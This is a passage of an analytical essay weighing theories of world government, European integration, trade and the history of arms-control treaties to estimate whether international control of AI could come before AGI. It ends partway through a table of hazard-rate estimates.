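3. In a world society, states settle their disputes without violence. None has a duty to help another, however, so a single aggressive government could destroy the peace.
4. Under collective security, states defend one another, but any of them may still leave and rearm.
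5. In a world state, the authority to use force belongs to the whole, and members can no longer leave.

States may skip stages or slip back. Wendt argues that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War, the conquered peoples would eventually have broken away, or the victors would have had to recognise them as equals and so create a world state. He compares this kind of process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. That exception matters a great deal for the world as a whole, because the weapons that push states towards union could also kill most of the people in them.

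The last step is the hardest to believe, because the great powers would give up the most. Small states would gain from a law that bound the strong, but a great power can already treat weaker states much as it likes. Wendt answers that destructive weapons will spread until great powers find it safer to give everyone else enforceable rights. His examples in 2003 were North Korea and al-Qaeda. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the great powers responded with sanctions and negotiations, and none offered to share authority over its own armed forces.

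Wendt later decided that he needed a further argument to get from a general peace to a world state. *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015) argues that sovereignty contradicts liberal democracy. In a democracy, power is supposed to answer to the people it affects, yet the Iraqis killed in the American invasion had no say in it. Wendt thinks that once liberal democracy is universal, this contradiction will keep the world unstable until a world state resolves it. This argument makes the last step easier to understand but harder to date. In 2003 Wendt wasn't sure that the process depended on democracy at all, but the later version assumes that democracy spreads everywhere, so dating the world state now also requires estimating when that will happen.

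In the same lecture, Wendt offered three trends as evidence: the long fall in the number of independent political units, the consolidation of the European Union, and great powers' growing habit of asking the United Nations to authorise the use of force. Taagepera derived his date near 4000 from the record of the first trend. The European Union has since lost Britain, though it has begun to finance arms purchases jointly. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without UN authorisation and annexed part of it. Wendt's theory allows for such reversals, but they weaken these trends as evidence for a world state in a century or two.

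Wendt's estimate of when a world state will form does not follow from his theory. In a January 2003 draft, he predicted one within 100 years. By December he had changed this to 100 to 200 years, and in 2015 he still said 100 or 200, adding that nothing depended on the number.

Wendt's own stages suggest a slower pace. He treats the European settlement of 1648 as an example of states entering the second stage. In 2015, 367 years later, he thought the peace of the third stage was basically complete only in the global north. If the remaining stages took as long, a world state would be many centuries away. Wendt could reply that nuclear weapons have sped up the process, but he has no measure of how much.

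### Shannon's objection

Wendt, who claimed that a world state is inevitable, helped found constructivism, a school whose members hold that the interests and enmities of states come from ideas and choices and are not fixed. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) argued that a constructivist can call a world state possible but not inevitable, because people who make the international order through their choices can also make a different one, and history can go backward as well as forward. He also thought that talk of inevitability distracts from the question of which conditions would make a world state possible.

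In 2003, Wendt had tried to answer this objection in advance. He wrote that many paths lead to a world state and that people choose among them. He also warned that people could use belief in an inevitable end to excuse war against those who resisted it. The summary of the 2005 exchange between Shannon and Wendt lists three benefits of thinking about history in terms of an end state. Such thinking makes people aware that their everyday actions help or hinder the outcome, gives them hope, and encourages them to believe that collectives can decide their own fate.

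This is a good answer to the charge that Wendt leaves people with nothing to do, but it doesn't explain why each generation could not refuse the last step. If collectives can decide their own fate, they can decide against a world state, so Shannon has the stronger argument about inevitability.

Inevitability matters little to a forecaster, though. An event with a constant 0.01% chance of happening each year will almost certainly happen if the world lasts long enough, but the median wait is about 6,900 years, and the chance of it happening in the next century is only about 1%. Wendt could be right that a world state is inevitable, and someone planning for this century could still ignore it.

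### Mearsheimer on institutions and oceans

Like Herz, the realist John Mearsheimer starts from states' fear of one another, but he expects anarchy to last. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that institutions have little independent effect on what states do. Powerful states create them and follow their rules only when it suits them. No government can be sure what another will want in ten years, and if it guesses wrong, it may have no one to rescue it. It would therefore be reckless to hand its defence to a body it doesn't control.

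In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer added an argument from geography. Armies lose much of their strength when they cross a sea and land on a defended shore, so a great power may dominate its own region but not a rival great power across an ocean. He made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority, meaning one that could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, but thought such superiority unlikely.

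The oceans are a serious obstacle to conquest, which is how large states have mostly grown, but not to union by consent, the route Wendt and Deudney mainly have in mind. Mearsheimer's exception, a decisive lead in weapons, would be another case of advanced technology coming before political integration.

The argument about institutions is harder to answer. In an early reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt argued that the basic structures of international politics are social as well as material. He pointed out that Americans find 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones, which shows that anarchy doesn't always produce fear. But Britain and the United States stopped fearing each other without merging their armed forces, so the example is better evidence for peace between states than for union. Wendt also concedes that European Union members, which have pooled much else,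 have been least willing to give up control of force.

Mearsheimer and Herz also drew opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons. Herz thought they had made insecurity universal, while Mearsheimer thought the superpowers would probably have feared each other considerably more without them. If Mearsheimer is right, nuclear weapons have made it easier for states to stay separate, although they were expected to push states to unite.

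Stirk argues that Mearsheimer also misreads the security dilemma when he cites it to show that states do best by gaining power at others' expense. In Herz's version, states fear each other because they are uncertain of each other's intentions, even if none of them is aggressive. The difference affects how long anarchy is likely to last, because inspections and long experience can reduce uncertainty but would do much less about a universal drive for power.

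### The need for a world community

Earlier realists were less hostile to world government. According to *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* (Scheuerman, 2010), mid-twentieth-century realists saw a world state as a desirable long-term goal, provided that reformers could also build the "supranational society" it would need. The best-known statements of this condition come from the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and from Hans Morgenthau.

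In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), Niebuhr argued that governments cannot create communities by decree. He thought most people obey the law because they feel they belong together, and police can deal only with the few who disobey. In his view, Americans who wanted to repeat the constitutional convention of 1787 on a global scale had forgotten that the thirteen colonies had already fought a war side by side. He knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared each other, although many had done so because they feared a common enemy. Morgenthau similarly argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that permanent peace required a world state, that a world state required a world community, and that no such community existed.

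A sense of community does not always come before national union. Italy became a single kingdom in 1861, when only a small minority of its people spoke Italian, and schools and conscription later did much to make them feel Italian. But Italy was united largely by military force, and nuclear powers cannot unite each other that way. Voluntary union seems to require some sense of community beforehand.

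Wendt accepts much of this, since the states in his theory develop a common identity before they give up sovereignty, but he is more confident that the identity will grow. Memories of two world wars helped to unite Western Europe, and he suggests that a disaster such as a regional nuclear war might do the same for the world. He and Niebuhr disagree mainly about whether a shared danger can replace a shared enemy. The response to Covid-19 favours Niebuhr. Jebari and Adler recall that governments hoarded protective equipment and tests, pointlessly closed borders, and in some cases spread disinformation about foreign vaccines.

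### Dates, directions and tests

None of these theories can be used to calculate a date, as an engineer can calculate when a reservoir will overflow. Nobody has measured how fast the pressure on states is growing or how much would make a great power give up its independence. Wendt gives a number, but someone who accepted every step of his theory could just as well choose 1,000 years.

| Theory | What it yields | What would count against it |
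|---|---|---|
| Herz, 1957 version | A direction: the end of the territorial state | Nuclear-age states that keep their territory and independence for generations, as they have so far |
| Deudney | A direction: shared restraints on weapons | Many decades in which weapons become more destructive and spread further while great powers accept no new restraints |
| Wendt | A direction, with a separate guess of 100 to 200 years | A long peace among democratic great powers, none of which moves towards giving up its right to use force |
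| Shannon | Neither: a world state is possible | Strong evidence that separate systems of states end in union whatever people choose |
| Mearsheimer | Continued anarchy, with no end date | A great power that repeatedly obeys an institution on vital questions of security when it could safely refuse |
| Niebuhr and Morgenthau | A sequence: community, then government | A lasting voluntary union of peoples who had little sense of community when they formed it |

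Wendt's theory is the hardest of these to test because it allows for long reversals, so neither a world war nor the collapse of the United Nations would refute it. Wendt suggests testing it against the histories of existing states and in computer simulations. These could show whether the struggle for recognition tends to unite separate groups, but they would show little about how long unification would take among nuclear powers.

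A forecaster can still give Wendt's guess some weight as one informed opinion. A constant hazard of 0.5% a year would give a world state about a 31% chance by 2100. Someone who put one-tenth of their weight on 31%, and the rest on the 1% or 2% that the record of empires supports, would get about 4%. That is probably too high, because a constant hazard treats a world state as equally likely every year, while Wendt expects the world to complete several stages first.

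Both theories make lower degrees of integration more plausible than a world state. Deudney's restraints would leave states in existence, and even Mearsheimer's states join institutions that serve their interests. Neither theory shows when great powers would agree to control a particular weapon, but there are past cases of such agreements to measure, and there are none of a world state.

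## Testing whether economic integration leads to political union

A more familiar reason to expect a united world is trade. The argument is that countries that trade heavily need common rules, then institutions to apply them, and eventually something like a common government, and that this process will be well advanced before anyone builds a dangerous new technology. The argument fails if trade doesn't lead to political union, or if it does so too late.

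### Functionalism and spillover

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany proposed leaving sovereignty alone and setting up international agencies for particular jobs, such as running railways or airlines. People would come to rely on these agencies, and governments would gradually have less to fight over. This approach is called functionalism. Paun's *Neofunctionalism* contrasts Mitrany's reliance on technocrats, whose cooperation was supposed to spread more or less automatically, with Ernst Haas's reliance on self-interest.

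Haas developed his version in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded in 1951. His mechanism is known as spillover:

1. Governments hand one industry to a shared authority for limited, practical reasons.
2. Officials find that they cannot run that industry in isolation. Steel prices depend on taxes, wages and rail freight, so pressure builds to integrate those too.
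3. Firms and unions that benefit come to see their future as tied to the new authority, and they lobby for it to succeed.
4. Other industries notice the benefits and ask for the same treatment.
5. As more decisions move to the centre, people's loyalties and expectations follow, and a political community forms.

In this account, a steelmaker who wants cheaper coal is enough to start integration, and nobody has to want a united Europe. But the founders did want one. Jean Monnet, the French planner who drafted the coal and steel plan, saw it as the first step to a united Europe, and Robert Schuman, the foreign minister who proposed it, said it would make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible".

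### What happened in Europe

The Coal and Steel Community is poor evidence for spillover. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call it mainly a paper tiger. When its common market opened in February 1953, it abolished tariffs and quotas that did not exist at the time. Governments kept the barriers that mattered: subsidised loans, price controls and discriminatory rail rates. France continued to control its steel prices in violation of the treaty, West Germany stopped breaking up its steel combines, and Italy kept using its temporary exemptions after they were due to end.

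Firms were supposed to sell at published prices, but most did not. The Community's executive, the High Authority, responded by allowing them to deviate by up to 2.5%, but the Community's court ruled this illegal. Alter and Steinberg remark that only the High Authority was really held to the rules.

In 1959, when Europe had far more coal than it could sell, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community asked its members to declare a crisis, which would have allowed it to set production quotas. France, West Germany and Italy refused. The founders had designed the Community for a shortage, which had ended partly because American coking coal had become cheap and plentiful. The Community was useful in later steel crises, but Alter and Steinberg find that even then it did not shift loyalties or cause integration to spread. Its treaty expired in 2002.

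European integration went a long way all the same, mostly through later treaties:

| Year | Years since 1951 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 3 | The French parliament rejects a European Defence Community |
| 1958 | 7 | The same six countries start the European Economic Community |
| 1968 | 17 | They complete a customs union |
| 1973 | 22 | Britain, Ireland and Denmark join |
| 1993 | 42 | The single market opens and the European Union is founded |
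| 1999 | 48 | Eleven members adopt the euro |
| 2009 | 58 | The Lisbon Treaty gives members an explicit right to leave |
| 2020 | 69 | Britain leaves |

By the 1990s, according to Andrew Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe*, European rules influenced matters as varied as wild bird habitats and voting in the World Trade Organization. Haas's opponents had failed to predict this degree of integration. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) point out in *Transformations in World Politics* that none of the leading realists of the 1950s believed European unification could succeed.

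Some integration did happen as Haas described. The countries that adopted the euro at first supervised their own banks. After the 2008 financial crisis that became hard to sustain, because one country's failing banks threatened the currency they all shared, and in 2014 the euro countries made the European Central Bank the supervisor of their largest banks.

Haas himself had given up on the theory long before. Niemann and Schmitter, in *Neofunctionalism*, date the theory's prime to before the mid-1960s, when events seemed to support it. Then in 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew French representatives from the Community's main decision-making body for about seven months, partly to stop majority voting. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), Haas wrote that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolescent because they rested on three assumptions that had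 not fit European governments since 1968. These were that integration leads to a definite set of institutions, that governments put their regional partners ahead of outsiders when the two conflict, and that governments decide in small, separate steps. By the 1970s governments faced industrial problems that a customs union did little to solve and that involved countries far outside Europe. Haas thought their efforts to cope were unlikely to produce any "final" set of regional institutions.

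This was too gloomy as a forecast for Europe, since the single market and the euro were still to come. But Haas was right that no final form was in sight, and fifty years later there still isn't one. Ben Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, defends Haas against critics who read his theory as more static than it was.

Britain's exit is a sharper test, because Haas had said who would defend integration. In the 2016 referendum, the main employers' federation and the trade union federation, representing the people with the most obvious economic stake, both favoured staying, much as step three predicts. Voters nevertheless chose to leave, by 52% to 48%. Britain also kept control of its army and nuclear weapons throughout its 47 years of membership, so the EU failed the test that separates a world state from lesser arrangements.

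Europe does provide a rough pace. If the great powers signed an equivalent of the 1951 treaty in 2030 and kept to the European timetable, they would adopt a common currency around 2078. In 2105 they would be where the European Union is now, with every member commanding its own forces and free to leave. Even that is probably optimistic, because the six founders were neighbours and the United States guaranteed their security for most of the period, which removed much of the fear that Mearsheimer thinks keeps states apart. The world as a whole has no outside protector. Ruggie and colleagues also stress that Haas distrusted universal laws of politics and aimed only to explain particular cases, so applying his theory to the whole world goes beyond what he intended.

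### Norman Angell and 1914

Trade might still help to unite the world indirectly, by preventing wars that would interrupt the process. The best-known case for this is *The Great Illusion* (1910), in which the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. He reasoned that much of a modern country's wealth consisted of credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy by trying to seize them, and that the damage would spread through the banks to the invader's own economy. For example, if German soldiers looted the Bank of England, German merchants would be ruined too.

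Angell argued that war had become futile, and he wanted to convince governments of this before they went to war. People often misremember him as having said that war had become impossible.

Europe's major economies were closely integrated when they went to war in 1914. According to the research site Our World in Data (2024), economic historians estimate that world trade had reached 30% of output in 1912, the peak of the first wave of globalisation. Britain was Germany's largest export market. Norman Angell was right that war would be economically ruinous, since it impoverished most of the victors along with the losers. But economic losses deter leaders from war only if they expect those losses and care about them more than whatever else is at stake. In 1914 several governments feared that their rivals would be stronger in a few years, and many people expected a short war.

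The outbreak of war in 1914 showed that heavy trade does not make war between great powers practically impossible. One war cannot show that trade has no effect on the risk of war, and a defender of Angell can fairly reply that countries now depend on each other far more than they did in 1912. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a smaller test with a similar result. The European Union had bought roughly 45% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021, and the prospect of losing that market did not stop the invasion.

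Angell did not foresee that a war costs other countries less if traders can route around it. In the first half of 2026, a war between Iran and the United States and Israel cut the Middle East's exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) by 47%. Other suppliers made up most of the loss, and world LNG exports fell by only about 1%, as Keaten (2026) reported in *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*. A resilient trading system is good for consumers, but it gives outside countries less reason to stop a war.

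The order of events in Europe also fits badly with the idea that trade produces union. Governments shared almost no authority in 1912, when trade was at its peak. They began to pool coal and steel in 1950, after two world wars had greatly reduced trade. France's immediate motive was fear of what Germany might do with its heavy industry. Much of Europe's trade then grew under institutions that politicians had created for other reasons.

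### Extrapolating the trade share

Jebari and Adler extend past trends to estimate how soon economic integration might lead to political union. They note that trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and that international institutions multiplied over the same period. They argue that if liberal theorists are right about the effects of trade and institutions, these trends suggest that a world system of governance would emerge within a few centuries, provided it is likely to emerge at all.

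The 63% overstates how much of the world's output is traded because it adds all exports to all imports. Every sale abroad therefore counts twice, and a car part that crosses three borders before final assembly counts again at each one. Altman and Bastian (2026), in *DHL Globalization Tracker*, count the value of traded goods and services only once. By their measure, about 20% of what the world produced in 2025 was traded internationally, below the record of 22% in 2008.

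Trade's share of world output has barely changed since 2008, whether measured by exports alone or by exports plus imports. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, puts exports plus imports at just over 60% of output in 2008 and about 59% in 2023. A chart in the World Bank's *Building Resilience in an Era of Structural Uncertainty* (2026) shows exports alone peaking at 31% and standing at 29% in 2024, the last year covered. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) gives world trade in goods and services as $34.65 trillion in 2025. That is just under 30% of world output of about $117 trillion, or roughly 59% once imports are added.

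The date given by a straight-line projection therefore depends almost entirely on where the line starts and ends. No particular trade share corresponds to political union, so the table uses 100% of output as an arbitrary endpoint. It takes the 2008 figure as 61%.

| Start of the line | End of the line | Change per year, in percentage points | Year it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 (30%) | 2022 (63%) | +0.30 | About 2145 |
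| 1972 (25%) | 2022 (63%) | +0.76 | About 2071 |
| 2008 (61%) | 2022 (63%) | +0.14 | About 2280 |
| 2008 (61%) | 2025 (59%) | −0.12 | Never |

Starting in 1972 gives the earliest date because that year came before a long boom, in which China opened to trade, the Soviet bloc collapsed and container shipping spread. Those things cannot all happen again. Starting in 2008 arguably biases the result the other way, since that year was a peak just before a financial crisis. The method gives 2071 or never, depending on the choice of years, so it can't support even a rough date.

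More recently, trade has grown faster than output. According to the WTO, the volume of trade grew by about 4.7% in 2025, while output grew by 2.9%. In October 2026, Keaten reports, the WTO forecast that goods trade would grow by 3.9% that year and output by 2.6%. If all trade grew at the rate for goods, a trade share of 59% of output would rise by less than one percentage point. Nearly half of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026 came from semiconductors, servers and other equipment for AI, so a slump in AI investment would remove much of that growth. A forecaster who takes the recent rise in trade as a sign that political union will come before AGI is therefore relying partly on the race to build AGI.

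The trade share is a bad indicator of political union, so extrapolating from it would be unreliable even if it had risen for longer. Singapore's trade is worth more than three times its output, yet Singapore is fully sovereign. Large countries, whose consent a world government would need, trade less in proportion to their size. China's trade fell from 65% of its output in 2006 to 38%, according to Our World in Data, while China became far more powerful. And when countries merge, the trade between them becomes domestic and drops out of the trade figures. The world's trade share would fall sharply if the members of the European Union became a single state, and it would be zero in a world state.

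The growth of institutions is more relevant evidence, but great powers have not joined many of these institutions. Jebari and Adler's examples include the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the International Criminal Court. The United States has not ratified the convention or joined the court, and China and Russia have not joined the court either. China is a party to the convention but rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. A world system of governance would need great powers to obey such rulings.

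Economic and political integration can evidently move in opposite directions for years. Even the rules of trade have weakened while trade has grown. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. WTO members are supposed to charge each other the same tariffs, apart from permitted exceptions such as free-trade agreements. According to Altman and Bastian, the share of world goods trade on these equal terms fell from 80% in 2022 to 72%. Yet goods trade grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in any half-year since 2011, apart from the rebound after the pandemic.

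Direct trade between the two strongest powers, the United States and China, has also fallen, from 3.5% of world goods trade in 2015 to 1.6% in early 2026. China supplied 22% of American imports in 2017 and 7% in the first five months of 2026. Altman and Bastian caution that much of this trade now passes through third countries, since the Chinese content of American imports had fallen only slightly by 2024. They also find that America's allies have largely kept their ties with China, so the world economy has not split into two blocs. But if trade is supposed to draw rivals into a common government, trade between these two countries matters more than the world total, and both governments have been trying to depend less on each other.

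### Technology and self-sufficiency

Advanced technology could also reverse economic integration. Mike Treder, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued this in a 2005 essay for IEET. He thought that trade and the fear of nuclear retaliation had prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both. Portable machines would make their own weight in products every day from local materials, and cheap solar power would replace imported oil, so a country with this technology would need little from its neighbours. It could also design weapons quickly and produce them in huge numbers overnight, and its rivals would find this much harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Governments would be tempted to strike first because they wouldn't know what weapons the others had.

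Treder rejected the possibility that self-sufficient countries would have less to quarrel about, perhaps too quickly, since countries have gone to war over oil. He also assumed, as Angell did, that trade restrains governments. If that restraint is as weak as the outbreak of war in 1914 suggests, losing it would matter less than he feared, and the cheap, easily hidden weapons would be the greater danger.

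If trade in goods ended, trade in services, which includes software and designs, could continue. The WTO puts services exports at $9.56 trillion in 2025. If all trade in goods had vanished that year and services had stayed the same, trade would have come to about 16% of world output, well below the 25% of 1972. That would be a drastic reversal, but countries would still not be self-sufficient. Because the reversal would come after the technology arrived, it could reduce the chance only of a union formed after that.

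AI has so far increased trade. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and the chips also need fast memory that comes mainly from South Korea. No country can yet make the most advanced AI chips by itself. WTO researchers cited by Altman and Bastian predict that AI could raise world trade in goods and services by more than a third by 2040.

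This dependence has not brought the main rivals, the United States and China, any closer to sharing authority. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment. China later limited exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. The American and Chinese governments have also subsidised chip factories at home to rely less on foreign suppliers.

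France faced a similar problem in 1950. West Germany, a recent enemy, had a strong position in materials that France needed for industry and defence, and France proposed putting both countries' production of them under a common authority. West Germany had good reason to accept, because it was still partly under Allied control and the plan offered a way back to equal standing. Neither the United States nor China is in that position, and each can hope to win the competition. Dependence on a scarce input gives governments something to bargain over, but whether they pool it or cut each other off depends on the political situation, which trade figures do not measure.

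## Measuring how long international control of a new technology takes

Rival states can control a weapon together without uniting. They agreed to ban the use of poison gas in 1925 and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and they stayed sovereign over almost everything else. A world state and a treaty on AI therefore need separate estimates. Someone who gives a world state a 1% or 2% chance by 2100 can consistently give the treaty a much higher chance, as Deudney's theory of shared restraints would also suggest.

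Another advantage of narrow agreements is that some already exist, so a forecaster can measure how long they took. The simplest measure is the control lag, the time between a technology's first use and a binding international agreement to control it.

### Four dates for each technology

Governments often propose controls long before they accept them, and accept them long before they allow verification. A single lag would hide these delays, so it is better to record four dates for each technology: its first use, the first serious proposal for international control, the first binding treaty, and the first treaty with a working verification system.

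| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1945 | 1915, on a large scale |
| First serious proposal | 1946 (1 year later) | 1899 (16 years earlier) |
| First binding treaty | 1968 (23 years later) | 1925 (10 years later) |
| First verified treaty | 1987, for the superpowers' own missiles (42 years later) | 1993 (78 years later) |

The treaty dates are signature dates. The treaties of 1925, 1968 and 1993 took another two to four years to enter into force, and a forecast of when control becomes legally binding would need to include those years.

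The measured lag also depends on the starting date. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. States signed it in 1987, 13 years after chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. But manufacturers had been selling these chemicals since about 1930, so the lag from first use was about 57 years. Counting from the first warning and counting from first use give the same answer for a technology whose dangers are obvious from the start, such as a bomb, but they may give different answers for AI.

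### Chemical weapons

In a declaration of 1899, Germany and other powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. When the German army released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915, it used cylinders instead of projectiles, so Germany could argue that it had kept to the wording. If the declaration counted as control, the lag measured from Ypres would be minus 16 years. It makes more sense to record the declaration as a first proposal, because it failed as soon as an army had a strong reason to get around it.

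The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed states to make and store them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so they promised only not to use gas first. The protocol had no inspectors. Italy ratified it and then used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well as use, obliges members to destroy their stocks, and gives an international organisation the right to inspect chemical plants. It followed the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The control lag for chemical weapons is therefore 10 years if measured to a promise that nobody could check, and 78 years if measured to a ban with inspectors. The 78-year figure is the better guide for a technology that a state could develop in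 secret.

### One world or none

The nuclear case began with a much more ambitious forecast. Between 1945 and 1947 many scientists and writers believed that the world had to unite or perish. Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Leo Szilard and others contributed to a popular 1946 book, *One World or None*. They argued, roughly, that no defence could stop every bomber, and that other countries would have the bomb within a few years because the physics was no secret. An arms race would follow, and because arms races between sovereign states tend to end in war, only an authority above the states could prevent war.

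Most of this was right. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, an arms race did follow, and nobody has built a reliable defence. The weak step was the inference that an arms race would lead to war, which looked strong at the time because the great powers had fought two world wars in 31 years.

James Burnham, an American political writer who had moved from Trotskyism to the right, expected either a world empire or the destruction of civilisation. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he argued that there was too little time to form a world government voluntarily, and he wanted the United States to build the empire before the Soviet Union could.

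Some writers at the time saw a third possibility. George Orwell suggested in October 1945 that because the bomb was so expensive, it would leave a few huge states unable to conquer one another, in "a peace that is no peace". The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars, because each side could retaliate. These forecasts described the next four decades far better than Burnham's.

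The world has stayed divided and survived, which is evidence against the short deadlines in these forecasts but weaker evidence against the fear of war itself. The superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and survival may make the risk look smaller than it was, because few people would have been left to assess the forecasts if the world had destroyed itself. The clearest mistake was to predict a common authority because the world needed one to be safe. Even if that need was real, states could go on living with the danger, as they did.

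The slogan also left out partial measures, such as the treaties on testing and on the spread of weapons that countries eventually agreed to while the world remained divided. If the only choices are union and ruin, such treaties seem hardly worth the effort.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The first detailed plan for control came from a committee under Dean Acheson, then the American under-secretary of state, and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Oppenheimer supplied much of the scientific reasoning. Their report of March 1946 started from the technical problem that a country building nuclear power stations learns most of what it needs for a bomb, and its reactors produce plutonium. Inspectors of national programmes would have to judge what each government intended, and would always know less than the engineers they were inspecting.

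The report therefore proposed that governments give up the dangerous activities. An international authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore, and run the plants that made material suitable for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Violations would then be easy to detect, because any government found mining uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

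The authority was to spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs, and perhaps a year's warning before the first bombs were ready. The plan relied on this warning more than on punishment. It was narrow in the sense set out earlier, since it covered one technology, but it would have transferred more authority than any arms treaty before or since.

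### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs only in stages, once the system of control was working.

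Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, then discuss enforcement. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed with no way of knowing what the Soviet Union was building. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

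Historians and political scientists disagree about how much Baruch's changes mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among these, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

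A more generous offer might well have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of the American design. He could expect to have a bomb in a few years, and he probably valued that more than anything the Americans could promise. The veto probably attracted more attention than it deserved, since a vote would hardly have stopped a great power that had decided to break the agreement.

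### From 1946 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next steps were much smaller. In 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that governments do not divert material to weapons. In 1963, after the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Counting the test ban as the first binding control gives a lag of 18 years from 1945, but the ban limited only where states could test and left them free to build as many bombs as they liked.

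The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was the first global treaty on who may have nuclear weapons. States without them promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, while the five that had tested them by 1967 kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty succeeded because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons out of other hands. The treaty required them to give up very little. China and France joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

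The 23-year lag is therefore for a much weaker form of control than the one proposed in 1946. Inspectors could not check the superpowers' own missiles until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. No international authority yet controls all dangerous nuclear work, so by the standard of the Acheson–Lilienthal report the lag is 81 years so far.

### A brief political opening

Zaidi and Dafoe also argue, in Hatz's summary, that the atomic bomb briefly widened what was politically possible. Between 1944 and 1951, powerful people took seriously ideas that would normally have sounded naive or extreme. The physicist Niels Bohr made the case for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt in person, and the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions.

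If this is right, the yearly chance of a treaty rises after a shock, then falls as governments build the new weapon into their plans and as companies and armed services come to depend on it. Poison gas fits the pattern to some extent, since the Geneva Protocol came within seven years of the end of the First World War. Chesterman makes the stronger general claim that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." Like Bostrom, he cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, and he adds the IAEA.

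But an opening only makes a treaty possible. The nuclear opening passed without a treaty, and the gas opening produced one that states could evade. Hatz notes that it is hard to reason from the atomic bomb because it is a single case, and history doesn't show what would have followed from a different offer. A forecaster could reasonably assume that agreement is more likely in the decade after a shock, but would have to guess how much more likely.

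### Technologies that never got a treaty

Poison gas and nuclear weapons are famous partly because states reached agreements on them. Averaging the delay before agreement in such cases gives too short an estimate, because it leaves out technologies that states have not yet agreed to control. A doctor would make the same error by measuring the length of an illness only in patients who had already recovered.

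The average leaves out cases like autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. No treaty limiting them is in force, although Chesterman dates the first campaign for global rules on them to about 2009 and a UN investigator called for a moratorium in 2013. Chesterman adds that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathised with its cause. There is also no treaty specifically on armed drones, which the United States first used in 2001, or on cyberweapons such as Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010.

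The usual correction is to count the waiting time in every case, finished or not. Dividing the number of treaties by the total number of years waited gives an estimate of the hazard rate:

hazard rate = treaties ÷ total years waited

International control took 10 years for poison gas and 23 for nuclear weapons. Counting only these two successes gives a rate of 2 in 33 years, or about 6% a year. Adding the three unfinished cases, which are autonomous weapons (17 years, counted from 2009), armed drones (25 years) and cyberweapons (16 years), lowers the rate to 2 in 91 years, or about 2% a year.

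| Cases included | Hazard rate per year | Median lag | Chance of a treaty within 10 years of first use |
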